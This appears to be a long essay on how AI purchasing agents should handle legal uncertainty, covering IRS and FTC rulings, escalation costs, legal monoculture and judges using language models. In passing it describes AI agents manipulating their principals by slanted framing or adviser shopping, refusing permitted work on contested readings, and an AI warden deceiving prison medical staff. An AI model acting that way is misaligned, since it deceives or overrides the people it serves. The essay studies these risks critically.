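An AI agent can draft most of these requests but can't always submit them. Only the taxpayer or a qualified representative, such as a lawyer or accountant, may sign a request to the IRS. The taxpayer must also declare under penalty of perjury that the facts are true and complete. For a company, an officer with personal knowledge of the facts must make this declaration. A federal election rule in the eCFR lets an "authorized agent" submit a question if it names its principal, but the drafters presumably had human agents in mind. The IRS's signing requirements slow an agent down, but they also give the person signing a strong reason to check what the agent wrote.

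### Why judges won't answer in advance

In 1793, President Washington's government wanted the Supreme Court's advice on what its treaties required of it while France and Britain were at war. The justices declined, mainly because the Constitution separates the courts from the executive. Federal courts still refuse to give advisory opinions, because the Constitution gives them power only over "cases" and "controversies". They also have a practical reason to refuse, since judges rely on opposing parties to expose the weaknesses in each other's arguments and a request for advice has no opposing party.

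A person with a real dispute can ask for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court let a drug company challenge a patent without first having to stop paying royalties and risk triple damages. Both sides have to disclose relevant evidence in such a case, and the plaintiff can freely drop the suit only at an early stage.

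The hotel could likewise ask a court to declare that it rejected three air conditioners in time, if the supplier disputed this. But the lawyers would cost more than the $2,100 at stake. A court might not hear the question about the handyman unless the regulator had threatened to enforce its reading.

### Relying on a wrong answer

Ignorance of the law is usually no defence to a criminal charge. Section 2.04(3) of the Model Penal Code, which has influenced many US states' laws, makes an exception for someone who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong. The statement may be in a statute, court decision or administrative order, or it may be an official interpretation by the officer or body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing that law. The defendant has to prove the defence.

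The open-textured word in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) was "near". Police officials let civil rights demonstrators gather across the street from a courthouse, and Louisiana then prosecuted their leader for picketing "near" it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because "near" leaves officials on the spot some room to interpret it, and the state couldn't permit the protest and then punish him for it. Maryland's highest court reached the opposite result in *Hopkins v. State* (1949). A minister had put up signs advertising his services after the local prosecutor advised him that they were legal, and the court held that this advice was no defence.

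A private lawyer's advice isn't an official statement, so it doesn't qualify under section 2.04(3). It may still help if the offence requires a deliberate violation, because it is evidence that the client thought she was obeying the law.

The hotel's owner couldn't base the defence on her agent's own reading of the law or the operator's, because neither is official, but she probably could base it on a ruling addressed to the hotel. It is less clear whether she could use the defence if the agent found the regulator's interpretation and acted on it without telling her. The Code requires a belief that the act is lawful, and she would have had no belief about it. A court might attribute the agent's reliance to her, much as it may attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer, but she would be testing a new argument at her own criminal trial. It is safer for the agent to show her the official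 text before acting and keep a dated copy.

A favourable ruling protects only the plan it describes. The IRS will revoke a letter ruling retroactively if the facts were wrong or have materially changed. Other taxpayers can't rely on the ruling, and the recipient can't apply it to a similar transaction. The US election law rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, however, lets anyone rely on an advisory opinion if their activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the one described, so an agent that finds such an opinion still has to interpret "material".

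### Is the answer worth its price?

The threshold for acting in doubt, p < B / (B + H), applies when the agent has nobody to ask. Here p is the chance that the act is illegal, B the benefit if it is lawful and H the harm if it isn't. Suppose the agent can get a correct answer at a cost of c. It will act only if the act is lawful, so asking is worth (1 − p)B − c on average. Acting without asking is worth (1 − p)B − pH, and refusing is worth zero.

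Asking therefore beats acting when pH is greater than c, and beats refusing when (1 − p)B is greater than c. Together, these conditions give

c / H < p < 1 − c / B

With B = 1, H = 9 and c = 0.2, the agent should ask when p is between about 0.02 and 0.8. Asking helps most at p = 0.1, the threshold for acting without advice, where acting and refusing are both worth zero and asking is worth 0.7. If c rises to 0.9, asking is no longer worthwhile at any value of p.

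Delay narrows the range because some of the benefit is gone by the time the answer arrives. An unreliable answer also narrows it. If the adviser is wrong one time in ten, whether the act is lawful or not, asking is worth 0.9(1 − p)B − 0.1pH − c.

| Answer | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| Correct and immediate | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| Correct, but the delay reduces B from 1 to 0.6 | 0.06 and 0.67 |
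| Immediate, but wrong one time in ten | 0.04 and 0.39 |
| Both delayed and unreliable | 0.08 and 0.24 |

Unreliability reduces the upper limit most, because a mistaken "yes" causes nine units of harm. An official source doesn't solve this problem. If the regulator wrongly approves the handyman's work, the owner may escape a fine, but the refrigerant can still injure the handyman.

The formula also shows when an agent shouldn't ask. A licensed technician costs $90, so if the handyman would do the work free, B is only $90. If the agent is 50% sure that the law forbids the handyman to do it, a correct answer is worth at most $45 to the hotel compared with hiring the technician, too little to justify paying a lawyer $500. But a hotel chain that expects 400 such repairs could save $36,000, so the same answer might be worth up to $18,000.

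In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult lawyers in hard cases, but warn that doing so for every legal question would make agents dramatically less efficient. An operator can reduce these consultations by asking each question once on behalf of all its agents, but if the answer is wrong, all of them will make the same mistake.

### Who should get the question?

Escalation means that an agent refers a decision to a human or an institution instead of deciding itself. The obvious ladder starts with the user and goes on to the operator, a lawyer and finally the regulator, with each step usually slower and more expensive than the one before. But the agent should skip anyone who can't supply what it lacks:

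- The owner knows facts about the hotel and can decide which legal risks to take with it.
- The operator knows how its software works and what it has already agreed with suppliers. The agent shouldn't send it the hotel's secrets just because it has a question.
- A lawyer can judge whether a reading is arguable.
- The regulator can say how it will enforce the law. The agent should get the owner's consent before asking, because the request may become public or attract an inspector.

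The message should state the planned act, the disputed words, the best argument on each side, any facts the agent hasn't checked, the deadline and the safest alternative. In the handyman example, the agent could write to the owner: "The handyman can tighten the mountings today. I think the law allows this, but the regulator's website says the job needs a licensed technician, so you could be fined. A technician costs $90 and can come on Thursday. Shall I book one?"

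While it waits, the agent can take steps that are clearly lawful and easy to reverse, such as moving the guests to quieter rooms. The FTC similarly lets health-care providers discuss a proposed joint programme with customers before it answers, but not agree on prices. An agent that goes further before it gets an answer can lose the protection it was waiting for. If the providers have already started the conduct they are asking about, the FTC will refuse to give an opinion and may investigate them instead. If a taxpayer completes a transaction before the IRS issues its ruling, the taxpayer has no protection if the IRS later revokes that ruling.

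Waiting for a reply can also be risky when a legal deadline is approaching. If the owner hasn't replied by the last safe day for rejecting faulty units, the agent should send a notice that preserves her right to reject them, provided she has authorised it to do so. But if the agent doubts whether an act is allowed, it should treat her silence as a refusal.

### Do agents know when to ask?

Being able to ask someone doesn't help an agent that doesn't notice its own uncertainty. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 20 language models questions that they shouldn't have answered directly, for example because information was missing or a premise was false. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at withholding a direct answer.

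In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from programming tasks and let agents question a simulated user. Asking for the missing details improved the agents' results considerably, but the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. The experiments weren't about law, and the models they used are now old. A developer could run a legal version with pairs of similar cases, one settled by a binding precedent and the other still open, and check that the agent asks about the open case but proceeds with the settled one without asking.

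An agent can also ask so often that people get used to saying yes and stop reading its requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

Asking less often can be safer, provided the agent is reasonably good at choosing what to ask. Suppose an agent sends a hotel manager 200 requests a day, four of them for illegal acts, and she is so tired of reading them that she catches only 30% of the bad ones. On average, 2.8 illegal acts get through. If the agent sends her only the 20 most doubtful requests, it might leave out one of the four. But if she reads those 20 carefully and catches 90% of the bad ones, an average of only 1.3 illegal acts get through, including the one she never saw.

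An agent can also steer the answer by how it frames the question. "The mountings need a quick turn with a wrench. Shall I send the handyman?" is accurate, and almost any owner would say yes. An operator can make this harder by requiring every request to include the best reason for refusing. The operator can also send the owner a few test requests that she ought to refuse, and check whether she does.

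An agent can also steer the answer by choosing whom to ask. The European Commission (2025) has guidelines on preventing "BTI shopping", in which a trader looks for the customs authority that will give the most convenient tariff ruling. The IRS makes taxpayers disclose whether they have asked about the same or a similar issue before. An agent should likewise tell a lawyer or owner who else it has asked and what they answered.

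### Can regulators keep up?

Regulators set up these procedures when a person needed days to write a request. The FTC has issued just over 100 advisory opinions on health care since 1982, according to its guidance. If 10,000 purchasing agents each sent the FTC one well-drafted question, its staff could not answer them soon enough to be useful.

Answering requests for guidance has long strained agency staff, and AI agents would make the problem worse. ACUS's *SEC No Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act* (1970) quotes a description of how much staff time even a routine request takes, and doubts that the SEC could make the best use of important questions while people treated no-action letters as a clearance device. In November 2025, the SEC's staff stopped giving substantive answers to most companies that wanted to leave shareholder proposals out of their annual-meeting documents,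 citing limited resources after a government shutdown. A company could still get a letter by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, but the staff would rely solely on that declaration, so an agent would learn nothing about the law from the letter.

The SEC has long encouraged people to research the existing authorities before they ask and to send in the results. Agents are well suited to this research, and many would find they didn't need to ask. Fees also discourage idle questions, but a large operator can afford $43,700 more easily than a small hotel can. The better solution may be to let more people rely on each answer, as the election rule does. The IRS, by contrast, ordinarily won't issue rulings to business associations.

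### Official answers from software

Agencies can also answer questions with their own software. *Automated Agencies* (2025), by the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, examines tools such as the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers a series of questions and then gives an answer. Blank and Osofsky use the word "simplexity" for guidance that presents complicated law as if it were simple. A simple answer can be wrong in the taxpayer's favour or against him, and he usually can't hold the agency to it.

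Language models make such tools more flexible but not necessarily more accurate. In 2024, The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. It used an older model, and a current one would probably do better. Even so, if the regulator's chatbot and the hotel's agent run on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Unless the agency has promised to stand by the chatbot's answer, the agent should use it only to find the official text.

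A regulatory sandbox offers closer supervision to companies that build AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority. If the developer keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority won't fine it for breaking the Act, but the developer remains liable for harm to other people. The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026, but the 2026 amendments extended the deadline. The operator of a purchasing agent could use a sandbox to find out whether its escalation system is adequate, but sandboxes aren't available for questions like whether the hotel owner's handyman may tighten a mounting.

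Agents could use official answers more easily if authorities published them in a form that software can process. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020) discussed doing this for rules, and an authority could do the same for its rulings. Each published ruling would include the question, the facts the answer depends on, who may rely on it, when it expires and whether the authority has revoked it. The EU already publishes its tariff rulings in a database. With such a record, the hotel's agent could check within a second whether a ruling on tightening mountings was still in force. It would still have to decide whether the ruling covers a handyman who replaces a worn mounting instead of tightening it.

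## Can agents interpret the law without taking over the role of courts?

Suppose the hotel's agent finds no ruling on whether a handyman may replace a worn mounting. It reads the licensing statute, concludes that the job needs a technician and books one. The agent has interpreted the law, but it hasn't done a court's job, just as the owner wouldn't have if she had read the statute herself.

Everyone who tries to obey a law has to interpret it. A judge also adjudicates, so her reading binds the parties and, as a precedent, may bind lower courts too. The agent's reading has no such force. The handyman may dispute it, and a court that hears the dispute needn't give it any weight.

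This distinction would settle the matter if each agent read the law separately for one hotel. But suppose one model runs the purchasing agents of 40,000 hotels and reads the statute the same way for all of them. Handymen across the country would lose this work, although no court had considered whether the statute forbids it.

### From reading to ruling

The worry that agents will displace courts rests on an argument with three premises:

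1. Applying an open-textured term to an unsettled case requires a choice between competing interests.
2. Choices that bind the public belong to institutions that answer to the public, such as legislatures and courts.
3. The readings of a few widely used models bind the public in practice, because people can't act against them and disputes about them never reach a court.

If all three are true, the companies that train these models are making choices that belong to public institutions.

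Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025) includes an example of a model making an interpretive choice that a user could miss. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the quartering of soldiers in private houses. Coan and Surden asked two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whether it stops the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house without permission. One model applied the literal meaning of "soldier" and the other didn't, so they reached opposite conclusions. Both answers were coherent and persuasive, and a user who saw only one might not have realised that the model had chosen between the amendment's words and its underlying principle.

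A model that answers only when the law is clear still has to make such choices, because it needs a standard for how clear a meaning must be before it counts as settled. Coan and Surden point out that constitutional theorists are nowhere near a consensus on that standard.

Even if one of the two models was simply wrong about the governor, as a follower of Dworkin would say, somebody still has to decide which one. A better reply is that many legal questions leave very little to choose. Coan and Surden put some age limits and statutory deadlines in this group, and a purchasing agent probably deals with more deadlines than constitutional principles. The premise about choices is therefore true of only part of an agent's work.

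An objection to deciding cases by poll helps show why public choices might belong to accountable institutions. During a Supreme Court argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English might be the most useful way to settle a statute's ordinary meaning. Pruss and Allen (2025) reply in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that a judge who let such a poll, or a language model's imitation of one, decide the case would violate her duty to decide it herself. A coin flip would also keep her biases out of the result, but it would not be legitimate.

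Private organisations nevertheless decide what open terms mean all the time. An insurer's claims department may decide thousands of times a year what counts as "landscaping". People tolerate this because a policyholder who disagrees can sue, and a court then makes the final decision. The argument that agents displace courts therefore depends mainly on whether people can still act against a model's interpretation or challenge it in court.

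Whether an agent can interpret the law without taking over the role of courts depends on what the agent does. If it only advises the hotel's owner, she can ignore the advice, ask a lawyer or try another model. If it refuses to book the handyman, she can call him herself. She would be much more constrained if handymen took bookings only through agents and all the agents ran on the same model. And if an insurer's agent rejects her claim, she is subject to the interpretation of a model she didn't choose.

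People are most exposed when an agent exercises government power. *Law-Following AI* imagines a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. But if the warden is an AI agent that deceives the medical staff, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the state is immune, the staff didn't know, and the civil rights statute allows claims only against a "person". He would have the same problem if the agent had honestly misread the rules on medical care, so the premise about binding readings is plainly true in this setting.

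### Every van at seven o'clock

Agents could also change how the law works even if they make no mistakes. Suppose a city bans deliveries before 7 a.m. to keep lorries from waking people at 4 a.m. The police have never fined a van that arrived at 6.50. If every purchasing agent obeys the ban exactly, all the vans arrive at 7 and block the street.

Legislators often write rules expecting officials to enforce only some of them, some of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues mention research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The size of a penalty can also depend on partial enforcement. If a city catches one offender in 100 and wants each offence to cost $5 on average, it has to set the fine at $500. Once cameras and software catch everyone, the average penalty per offence rises to $500, 100 times what the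 city intended.

It matters whether agents obey the law themselves or enforce it against others. An agent that schedules its own van to comply with a rule doesn't punish anyone. *Law-Following AI* argues that governments could conduct fewer investigations and searches if they could trust agents to obey the law, which would leave people with more privacy. Kolt worries more about agents that catch and penalise every minor infraction. They could make civil disobedience impossible, and could punish people before a court has heard their challenge to a law. Companies that control such agents might also enforce some laws and overlook others to suit their business.

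Strict compliance may at least expose bad laws. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. This could work for the delivery ban, because shopkeepers would soon complain to the council. It is less likely to work for a law that mainly burdens prisoners or recent immigrants, who have little influence over legislators.

### How would a court ever hear the question?

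Courts develop the law by deciding disputes, and a dispute usually begins when somebody acts on a contested reading. For example, a contract may let a buyer reject goods "within 30 days of delivery" without making clear whether delivery includes installation. Suppose 10,000 buyers a year face this question, and half of them reject goods because they think installation is included. If one rejection in 100 leads to a lawsuit and one lawsuit in 25 leads to an appeal ruling, there will be two rulings a year that could settle the question.

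Suppose that agents make these decisions, and all of them forecast a 70% chance that a court would count from arrival. If they act on the forecast, nobody rejects goods late or sues, so no court rules on the question. Later models may then learn from thousands of contracts and letters that treat arrival as the settled meaning. Their forecast could rise to 95% even though no judge has considered the question.

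The number of cases might rise instead, because agents also make it cheaper to sue. Kolt expects agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and, where possible, courts to pursue their goals. A hotel won't spend $5,000 on lawyers to recover $2,100, but it might spend $50 on a claim its agent drafted. Courts would then have more disputes than their judges could handle. Whether the law loses its test cases depends partly on whether agents tell their principals about respectable minority readings, since a principal who never hears of one won't litigate over it.

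Owners can test some readings without breaking any law, for example by paying under protest and suing to get the money back. That is harder with a criminal prohibition, because a court may refuse to interpret the prohibition until somebody has broken it or faces a credible threat of prosecution. An agent that avoids every doubtful act will never create such a case.

Shared models also change the pattern of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 human advisers each answer the same question for a different client, with an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. About 100 clients get bad advice. If one model with a 5% chance of error advises everyone, the average falls to 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Clients may reasonably prefer the model, and its developer can correct everyone's advice at once. But the mistake is harder to discover. If a buyer's and a supplier's agents both make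 it, the two sides have no disagreement to take to court, as they might with human advisers.

Kolt points out that most agents are likely to run on a handful of base models, and warns of a "legal monoculture". The same model could even help write a law and later interpret it. A Brazilian city used ChatGPT to draft legislation in 2023. If a legislature's drafters, a hotel's agent and a judge's clerk all rely on one model, a peculiarity in how it interprets a word could affect the work of all three without anyone noticing.

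### One judge, every agent

Power can also become concentrated inside the courts. *Law-Following AI* asks what would happen if a single federal trial judge could change the interpretation that every law-following agent uses. Her mistakes would do more harm, her personal legal philosophy would have more influence, and interested parties would put more pressure on her. This would be true even if she acted in good faith and nobody bribed or threatened her.

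O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that a panel of trial judges, drawn at random from around the country, might hear disputes about the law governing such agents. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases because these cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance. Random selection would also stop plaintiffs from choosing a court where they know which judge will hear the case.

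A panel of three judges protects well against one eccentric judge. If judges decide independently and one in five would adopt some odd reading, a single randomly chosen judge adopts it 20% of the time, while at least two members of a three-judge panel adopt it only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). The panel doesn't protect against a mistake that most judges would make. If 60% would get the question wrong, a panel gets it wrong about 65% of the time. It also uses three judges where one would do, and it couldn't settle questions of state contract law, because state courts have final authority over them.

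Much of the problem would disappear if agents gave each ruling only its proper legal weight. A federal trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. An operator that applied one trial judge's reading nationwide would give that judge more power than the law does. But limiting a ruling's weight wouldn't help when the lawsuit is against a company whose software people use everywhere. In March 2026, a judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon accounts, and although the order was against one company, it affected any Amazon customer who wanted to use the assistant.

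### The trampoline and the pointed gun

Some judges, whose rulings bind other people, also use language models. Surveys show that most federal judges now use AI tools in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School's report of Eric Posner's April 2026 lecture.

Judge Kevin Newsom's concurrences are the best-known public examples of a judge using language models to help interpret legal text. In *Snell*, he asked ChatGPT whether installing a trampoline was landscaping, but the answer didn't determine the outcome of the case. Newsom proposed using models as "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit", alongside dictionaries, and stressed that no judge should apply the models' answers mechanically.

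In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber who pointed a gun at a shop cashier received a longer sentence because he had supposedly "physically restrained" the victim. Newsom asked three models several times for the ordinary meaning of that phrase. In their answers, it consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. This matched the dictionaries and his own intuition, and he concluded that the longer sentence shouldn't have applied. But the court upheld the sentence because its own precedent required it to.

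Newsom asked models only what "physically restrained" meant, not whether the cashier had been physically restrained. Pruss and Allen would similarly separate a word's meaning from its application to a case. They accept that judges will consult models about the word "vehicle", as a flawed source of evidence, but think a model must never decide whether a parent with a pushchair broke a rule against vehicles in the park. But a definition can largely decide a case. If "physically restrained" requires tangible force, a robber who never touched the cashier has practically won the argument. A judge who asks a model only about meaning therefore still has to ask whether the definition suits the case.

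Pruss and Allen's more basic objection is that ordinary meaning isn't a fact for a model to discover. Textualists ask what words convey to a reasonable reader, and someone has to judge what is reasonable. Researchers who test models against surveys avoid this problem by treating the survey as the right answer. In one study, Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried different prompts until ChatGPT's answers about vehicles came close to those in an earlier survey. Pruss and Allen think this only reconstructed a result the researchers had already chosen. They expect judges to pick whichever models and prompts suit them, as critics say judges already do with dictionaries.

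This is a strong argument against letting a model decide a case, but a weaker one against letting a judge consult it. A judge who reads a model's answer, compares it with other evidence and explains her decision has still decided the case. Coan and Surden would even let models draft judicial opinions, as law clerks do, if the judge independently judges the instructions and the final text. They see the most promise in busy lower courts, where the alternative may be a judge's hurried reading.

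But they doubt that a model can remove judgment from deciding cases. Under their "law of conservation of judgment", a value choice that disappears from one stage of a decision reappears at another, for instance in the wording of the prompt. They tested this by giving GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. They told the models to answer as a Supreme Court justice, first with no interpretive method and then with four different ones. Two of these were rival descriptions of originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps its original meaning. The two models gave largely the same answers, but those answers depended heavily on the prompt. Both models also reversed their answers in every case when given standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could have made.

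GPT-4o was much steadier in an experiment by Posner and Saran. They repeated a test that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't. Law students showed the same pattern, but the judges showed the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, and none worked.

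A model that follows precedent leaves lawmaking to the courts that set the precedent, so on this evidence GPT-4o seems less likely than the judges to take over those courts' role. But every version of the appeal had a precedent to follow or reject. The displacement argument concerns cases in which earlier rulings leave a choice. Those cases are closer to Coan and Surden's constitutional questions, where the models changed their answers to agree with whoever argued last. Both experiments used models released in 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may be harder to persuade.

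Posner doubts that models will replace judges. The models can't reliably explain what produced their decisions, and they learn from published opinions, which may conceal a judge's real motives. In a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Arbitrators by consent

The hotel and its supplier could agree in their contract to let software decide their disputes. This would avoid much of the accountability objection, because the decision would bind only people who accepted the procedure. Posner thinks AI adjudication may spread first in private arbitration, where decisions could be faster and much cheaper. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitration system. When the system launched in November 2025, it handled only construction disputes that the parties wanted decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator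 had to review each award.

Consent is a good justification for AI arbitration when two businesses negotiate the clause, but a poor one when a customer has to accept it to open a bank account. A bank that deals with thousands of similar disputes also has more reason than any one customer to learn which arguments tend to succeed with the model.

Even fair arbitration has a drawback for everyone else. Awards are usually private and set no precedent, and US courts can overturn them only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator's evident partiality. If the hotel and its supplier arbitrate the meaning of "delivery" for $100, other buyers learn nothing from the result. Arbitration providers could reduce this problem by publishing anonymised awards and letting parties refer a doubtful point of law to a court.

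### Keeping a way to court

Letting a human override the agent is the most direct answer to the claim that people can't act against a model's reading. If the agent reads the statute as requiring a technician but the handyman has an arguable case, the owner can tell it to book him anyway. She will sometimes override a correct reading, so the operator should require her to acknowledge the risk and should not allow overrides based on readings that no competent lawyer would defend. An override also doesn't help the handyman if the owner is happy with the agent's refusal.

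People whose claims are rejected by an agent need notice and a chance to appeal. The insurer should tell them that software made the decision, which words it relied on and how to reach a person who can change it. This restores access to someone accountable, and eventually to a court, but it takes staff. If an agent decides a million claims a year, refuses 5% of them and one refusal in ten leads to an appeal, reviewers have 5,000 appeals to read, which takes 2,500 hours at half an hour each. Having the same model review its own refusals would save money, but policyholders would lose access to someone accountable.

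An appeal is hard to argue without knowing why the agent refused. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want ways to record an agent's reasoning, so that people can contest its decisions and courts can work out who is liable. Records also make hidden choices easier to find, provided they list the readings that the agent rejected. But they create risks for the principal. In a lawsuit, for example, the supplier might obtain a record in which the hotel's agent called its own position weak. And since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, a reviewer should check whether those reasons justify the decision.

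Courts keep final authority over the law only if agents follow their rulings. Suppose an appeal court rules on Monday that handymen may replace mountings. An agent that looks up current law could comply on Tuesday, unless its operator's standing instructions still require a technician. The operator has to find such instructions, work out which regions the ruling covers and tell owners which past decisions the ruling affects. It may have to repeat this work if a higher court reverses the ruling. Quick updates stop an agent from applying a reading that a court has rejected, but they don't address questions that never reach court.

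Variety among models makes it more likely that those questions will reach a court. If three developers' models require a technician and two don't, some hotels will use handymen, and a regulator may eventually challenge one of those hotels. The drawback is that two hotels on the same street get different advice, and owners may choose whichever model is most permissive. Different brands don't provide enough variety if the agents share a base model, and even separately trained models can give much the same answers. Variety also leaves the choice of interpretation with companies, whether there are five of them or one.

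The remaining safeguard is to limit the fields of law in which an agent may refuse to act based on its own reading. *Law-Following AI* gives priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and leaves the exact list open. In other fields, the agent could explain its reading and let the owner decide. Models would then make fewer contested choices for the public, but people who depend on obscure statutes would lose protection. For example, the refrigerant law would probably not be on the list, so the agent's refusal would no longer protect the handyman from breathing the gas.
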